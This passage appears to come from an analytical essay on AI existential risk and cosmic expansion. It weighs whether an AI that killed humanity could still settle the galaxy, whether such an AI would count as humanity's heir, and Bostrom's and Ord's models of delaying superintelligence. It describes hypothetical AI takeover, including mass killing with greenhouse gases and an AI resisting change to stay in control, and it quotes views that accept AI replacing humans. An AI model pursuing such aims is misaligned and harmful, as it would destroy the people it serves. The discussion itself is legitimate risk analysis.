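An AI with its own aims might also kill everyone before it had the industry to sustain itself. Vermeer suggests in Scientific American that a few hundred million tonnes of certain powerful greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable. These gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so they could go on killing survivors after the AI that released them had broken down.

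Such an AI would have to be reckless or badly mistaken about what it could do alone, but it might still have time to recover. Suppose it had a million robots that each lasted ten years and built 0.9 replacements on average. The last robot would stop working after about 1,300 years. If its computers kept running, the AI would have that long to raise the average to 1.1, at which point the number of robots would grow. Computer chips are the most likely weak point, because making them requires so many other industries.

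Some AIs might want so little that they wouldn't need the galaxy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to give its work a high score, which would take almost no resources to provide. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a single goal without a limit is enough to make an AI want everything it can get. If an AI has 20 goals, each with an independent 10% chance of being unlimited, the chance that all of them are limited is 12%.

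They add that even a limited goal could lead an AI to expand. An AI that wanted one car to be red could use any amount of energy checking the colour and building defences against anyone who might paint it blue, including aliens arriving millions of years later.

This assumes that the AI will act for any gain, however small. An AI that stopped when the result was good enough would not use a star to become slightly more certain about a car. An AI with a mixture of goals might also have one that expansion would frustrate. For example, an AI that wanted to remain unchanged and in control might refuse to send copies of itself to other stars, where they could develop different goals and become rivals. Hanson's world government would ban colonies for much the same reason.

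Rival AIs might destroy one another in a war, but if one working factory or one probe bound for another star survived, the war might only delay expansion. AIs can store copies of themselves on other planets, so they could be even harder to wipe out than people. Mutual destruction is most plausible early on, while they still depend on the same few power grids and chip factories.

Even if every machine stopped, another species might eventually leave Earth. Hanson says that if all the humans, other apes and land animals were killed, there would still be dolphins, and their descendants would have a very long time to develop. But if Carter was right about how slowly intelligence usually evolves, Earth probably won't stay habitable long enough for that to happen.

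### Whether AI would be humanity's heir

Human-made activity counts towards transforming the galaxy, and people would have made the AI. If people launched a self-replicating probe, the work of the probe and its successors would still count as human-made after everyone on Earth had died, even though other probes had built most of those successors. An AI that killed its makers is harder to classify, because the AI alone would have planned its expansion.

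The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known case for counting AI's transformation of the galaxy as humanity's in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to inherit human culture and develop it without human bodies or genes, much as children carry on from their parents.

Hanson considers AI to be literally a descendant of humanity. In the Info-Tech Research Group interview, he says that a descendant, in Darwin's theory, is anything in the future that shares features with you because you caused it to. Humans have passed on features through culture as well as genes for a very long time. He argues that evolution made people suspicious of rivals living alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones, and that people who fear AI are treating a descendant as a rival.

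He adds that our own ancestors might have been reluctant to accept us, because we have abandoned their gods and many of the traditions they thought essential. We still regard them as our ancestors, and he expects future AIs to think of themselves as human in the same way.

The comparison with children doesn't hold if the AI kills people. Descendants usually take over as earlier generations die of other causes, but this AI would have lived alongside the people it killed, making it their rival as well as their descendant. In Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, one contributor thinks of future AIs as grandchildren who will do wonderful things among the stars, but agrees that people shouldn't suddenly go extinct.

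Others have been more willing to accept it. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton asking whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, since humans had replaced earlier species. They also cite a report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

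Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence someday. In *Transcript*, Yudkowsky pictures a happy future of "beings of light" having fun inside computers powered by the Sun, perhaps with Earth kept as a park. So he objects to an AI that shares none of our concern for other minds, not to descendants without human bodies. Such an AI might also stop any other civilisation from arising within its reach, so tolerating it would reduce the variety of minds in the universe.

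Hanson is closer to this position than his talk of descent suggests. He says he wants humanity's descendants to become numerous and spread widely, as long as they find their lives about as happy or meaningful as most people always have. A galaxy of machines that experience nothing would not meet that condition, so he and his critics disagree mostly about what AIs will be like. Descent alone doesn't ensure that AIs would have such lives, because they could inherit our mathematics and engineering without anything that makes a life worth living.

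AI could also transform the galaxy without killing humanity. People would then survive on one planet while AI used the stars.

The table shows whether humanity would have transformed the galaxy in each case.

| | Galaxy transformed | Galaxy not transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | Yes, if people or machines acting for them did it. If an AI did it against their wishes, only if that AI counts as their heir | No |
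| AI kills everyone | Yes, if descent is enough to make AI our heir. No, if an heir must also share our values or be conscious, and this AI doesn't | No |

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and, if it does, a 70% chance of then transforming the galaxy. Suppose also that humanity has a 60% chance of transforming the galaxy if AI doesn't kill everyone. Humanity's overall chance is then 48% if such an AI doesn't count as its heir, and 62% if it does, because the AI's success adds 14 points. Either way, the first claim, as worded, has a probability of 60%, because it covers only the case where AI does not kill everyone.

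## Whether the galaxy can wait

If humanity would almost certainly settle the galaxy unless AI killed it first, there seems to be a strong reason to slow AI down. A century's delay would use up one ten-millionth of a billion years, while extinction would deprive humanity of all that time. Even slow spacecraft would have plenty of time to cross the galaxy after the delay.

This argument depends on how much distant lives matter, what happens to people during the delay, and whether humanity could reach the stars without superintelligence.

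### The price of a century

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins with a calculation that seems to favour haste. Stars are already burning with nobody using their light, so the longer we delay, the fewer people will ever live. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. With lifetimes of about a century, each century of delay loses 10²³ potential lives, or more than ten trillion per second. If people were minds running on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

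But Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because extinction would cost every future century at once. He takes the view of a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible and counts the happiness of people who would not otherwise exist. Suppose the settled stars would support equally good lives for T years if humanity started now. If humanity has a probability p of getting there and starts D years late, the expected value is proportional to

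p × (T − D)

A delay that raises the probability by Δ is worthwhile when

D < T × Δ / (p + Δ)

Let T be a billion years and Δ one percentage point. Since p + Δ can't exceed 1, the longest acceptable delay is at least 10 million years. If p starts at 50%, it is nearly 20 million. Bostrom gives "over 10 million years" without showing the calculation, but this is the simplest way to derive that figure. By the same formula, a century's delay is worthwhile if it improves humanity's chances by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

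### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Gravity holds the Milky Way together, so waiting doesn't put its stars out of reach. They use up fuel, but the smallest will burn for trillions of years, and new ones will keep forming.

More distant galaxies are moving away as space expands. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light-years, a region of about 20 billion galaxies. Measured on a map that expands along with space, the region's radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the region loses about three galaxies a year, a share of about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in five billion.

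| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but the 55 or so in our Local Group |

The percentages are much the same for any craft that can sustain at least 2% of light speed. Ord had already argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that this relative loss is what matters, and that it is too slow to justify "a grand strategy of haste". A delay could even increase the number of galaxies within reach if it led to faster craft. Craft 1% faster could reach about 3% more galaxies, enough to offset roughly 150 million years of waiting.

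In calculating his figures, Ord assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. If it doesn't, distant galaxies might stay within reach for longer, and humanity would lose even fewer of them by waiting.

### Other dangers during the wait

The main drawback of waiting a century is the risk of a catastrophe from something other than AI in the meantime, about 7% on Ord's estimates. That is 700,000 times the share of the billion years that the wait would use up, which is one in ten million.

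Suppose building superintelligence now has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Waiting a century at Ord's level of risk improves humanity's chances only if it lowers the risk from AI to below about 14%, because a 93% chance of surviving the wait times an 86% chance of surviving AI is about 80%. To achieve such a large reduction, people would have to use the century to learn how to control AI, or to make the world safer in other ways.

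A total utilitarian would therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years for one percentage point of safety. A pause that long wouldn't be sensible, because at a risk of 7% per century, humanity would have practically no chance of surviving it on one planet.

### People who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a safe superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, delaying it by ten years would lead to roughly 620 million deaths. To save more of the people now alive than would die waiting, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about eight percentage points. A total utilitarian who counts everyone who might live over the next billion years would accept the same delay to reduce the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

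Bostrom had noticed this conflict in 2003. On a "person-affecting" view, only the effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people alive today will die of old age before the benefits arrive.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom works out that balance. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People have about 40 years left on average. If they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately therefore gives them a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

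(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

His next model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls exponentially at a rate r. The best time to wait is

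t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if this is negative. In other words, people should wait until the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Beyond that point, they lose more from ordinary deaths than they gain from safer AI. The table gives that level of risk and some of Bostrom's waiting times.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
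|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow progress on safety can make an early launch look better, because waiting gains little. The results also depend on how people value the future. If they discount later years of life by 3% a year, the wait rises from zero to 29 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year.

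Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing, often for a few months or years. If medicine greatly slowed ageing without superintelligence, a much longer wait could make sense.

The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. If everyone had a constant 2.5% yearly chance of dying, about 200 million people would die in the first year, over three times the real number. Many people are young, so most of the deaths in those 40 years will come later. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the formula's eight-month wait becomes about 11 years. The right answer would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

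In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach. He argues that most people would be horrified by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for a sizeable risk of an AI apocalypse. Many of them also care about future generations, which the model leaves out. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took that risk.

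These are good objections to using the model as a guide to policy. The model counts only existing people, so it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity, even though in the second case the survivors could have descendants. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that this person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse overall.

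### How much the far future should count

Bostrom's 2003 argument for patience depends on the premises that creating additional happy lives is good and that lives a billion years from now matter about as much as lives today. If value instead falls by 1% a year, a century's delay destroys about 63% of the value of a galactic future, and a 1% improvement in the chance of reaching it justifies only about one year of waiting. At a discount rate of 0.01%, the same improvement justifies about a century.

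Most utilitarians reject the idea that lives matter less just because they come later, and discounting them does have strange results. At 1% a year, one death today would matter more than 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. But some people distrust any argument that gives this much weight to lives that may never exist, because numbers like 10²⁹ lives per second could seem to justify almost anything.

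Waiting can be worthwhile even if humanity never leaves Earth. On the total view, if humanity would otherwise last another million years there, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of at least 10,000 years. If it had only 10,000 years ahead, the same improvement would be worth a delay of a century.

Bostrom also assumes that the future lives would be worth living. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, argues that people who care about the long run shouldn't aim only to reduce existential risk, because they can also influence the future in other ways. A delay could make extinction less likely and still do more harm than good if it left a dictator in charge of the galaxy. It could also be valuable without making anybody safer, if it gave people time to agree on how to share power.

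### A pause that never ends

Waiting is much worse if the pause might become permanent. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists several ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might move their work to secret or military projects. Computers and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended. Or governments might keep extending the pause, because each new group of leaders found its own reasons to wait a little longer. He thinks a strict international ban would be at especially high risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

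Soares, who wants to stop the current race to build superintelligence, agrees that giving up superintelligence forever would be a terrible mistake. He argues that it is necessary for the best futures but far from sufficient, since it would also need the right goals. Working out what a good future looks like is extremely difficult, and he thinks human minds alone would do it much worse. He guesses that a future without superintelligence would be orders of magnitude worse than one with a superintelligence that shared our values.

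He also expects humanity to meet aliens eventually. He thinks that without superintelligence, humanity has about a 20% chance of keeping control of its part of the universe, because aliens or their AI would probably overpower it. He calls these numbers rough and unstable. Even if he is right, the threat from aliens is a reason to avoid a permanent ban but only a weak reason to avoid a delay of a century, since he expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away.

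Soares thinks people of ordinary intelligence would probably do fine if aliens didn't interfere. He expects them to settle a great many stars eventually, as long as dissatisfied groups could always leave and try something new. Without that freedom, he sees a big chance that humanity would get stuck in a bad state and never make much use of the stars.

### Reaching the stars without superintelligence

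The first claim allows for the possibility that humanity would need advanced AI to transform the galaxy, since a safe superintelligence might build the starships. Someone who expects humanity to settle the galaxy only with its help can still support a temporary delay in building it, but has much more to fear from a permanent one.

Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone if people build it now, and a 10% chance if they wait. If it doesn't kill them, humanity has a 90% chance of transforming the galaxy. Let z be the chance that the pause becomes permanent, and g the chance that humanity transforms the galaxy anyway if it does. Leaving out other dangers during the delay, waiting gives better odds when

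(1 − z) × 0.9 × 0.9 + z × g > 0.8 × 0.9

If humanity could never transform the galaxy without superintelligence, g is zero, and waiting is better only if the pause has less than about an 11% chance of becoming permanent. If g is 40%, the limit rises to 22%. If g is above 72%, waiting is better even if the pause is certain to be permanent.

Someone who shares Soares's view of the value of a galaxy without superintelligence should set the limit lower. If g is 90% but such a galaxy has only a tenth of the value, g counts as 9%, and the limit is 12.5%.

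The case for a permanent ban therefore needs a stronger premise than the first claim. It has to assume that humanity would probably fill the galaxy without ever building superintelligence. Humanity might still be able to do so if the ban allowed a narrower AI that could run a factory at another star.
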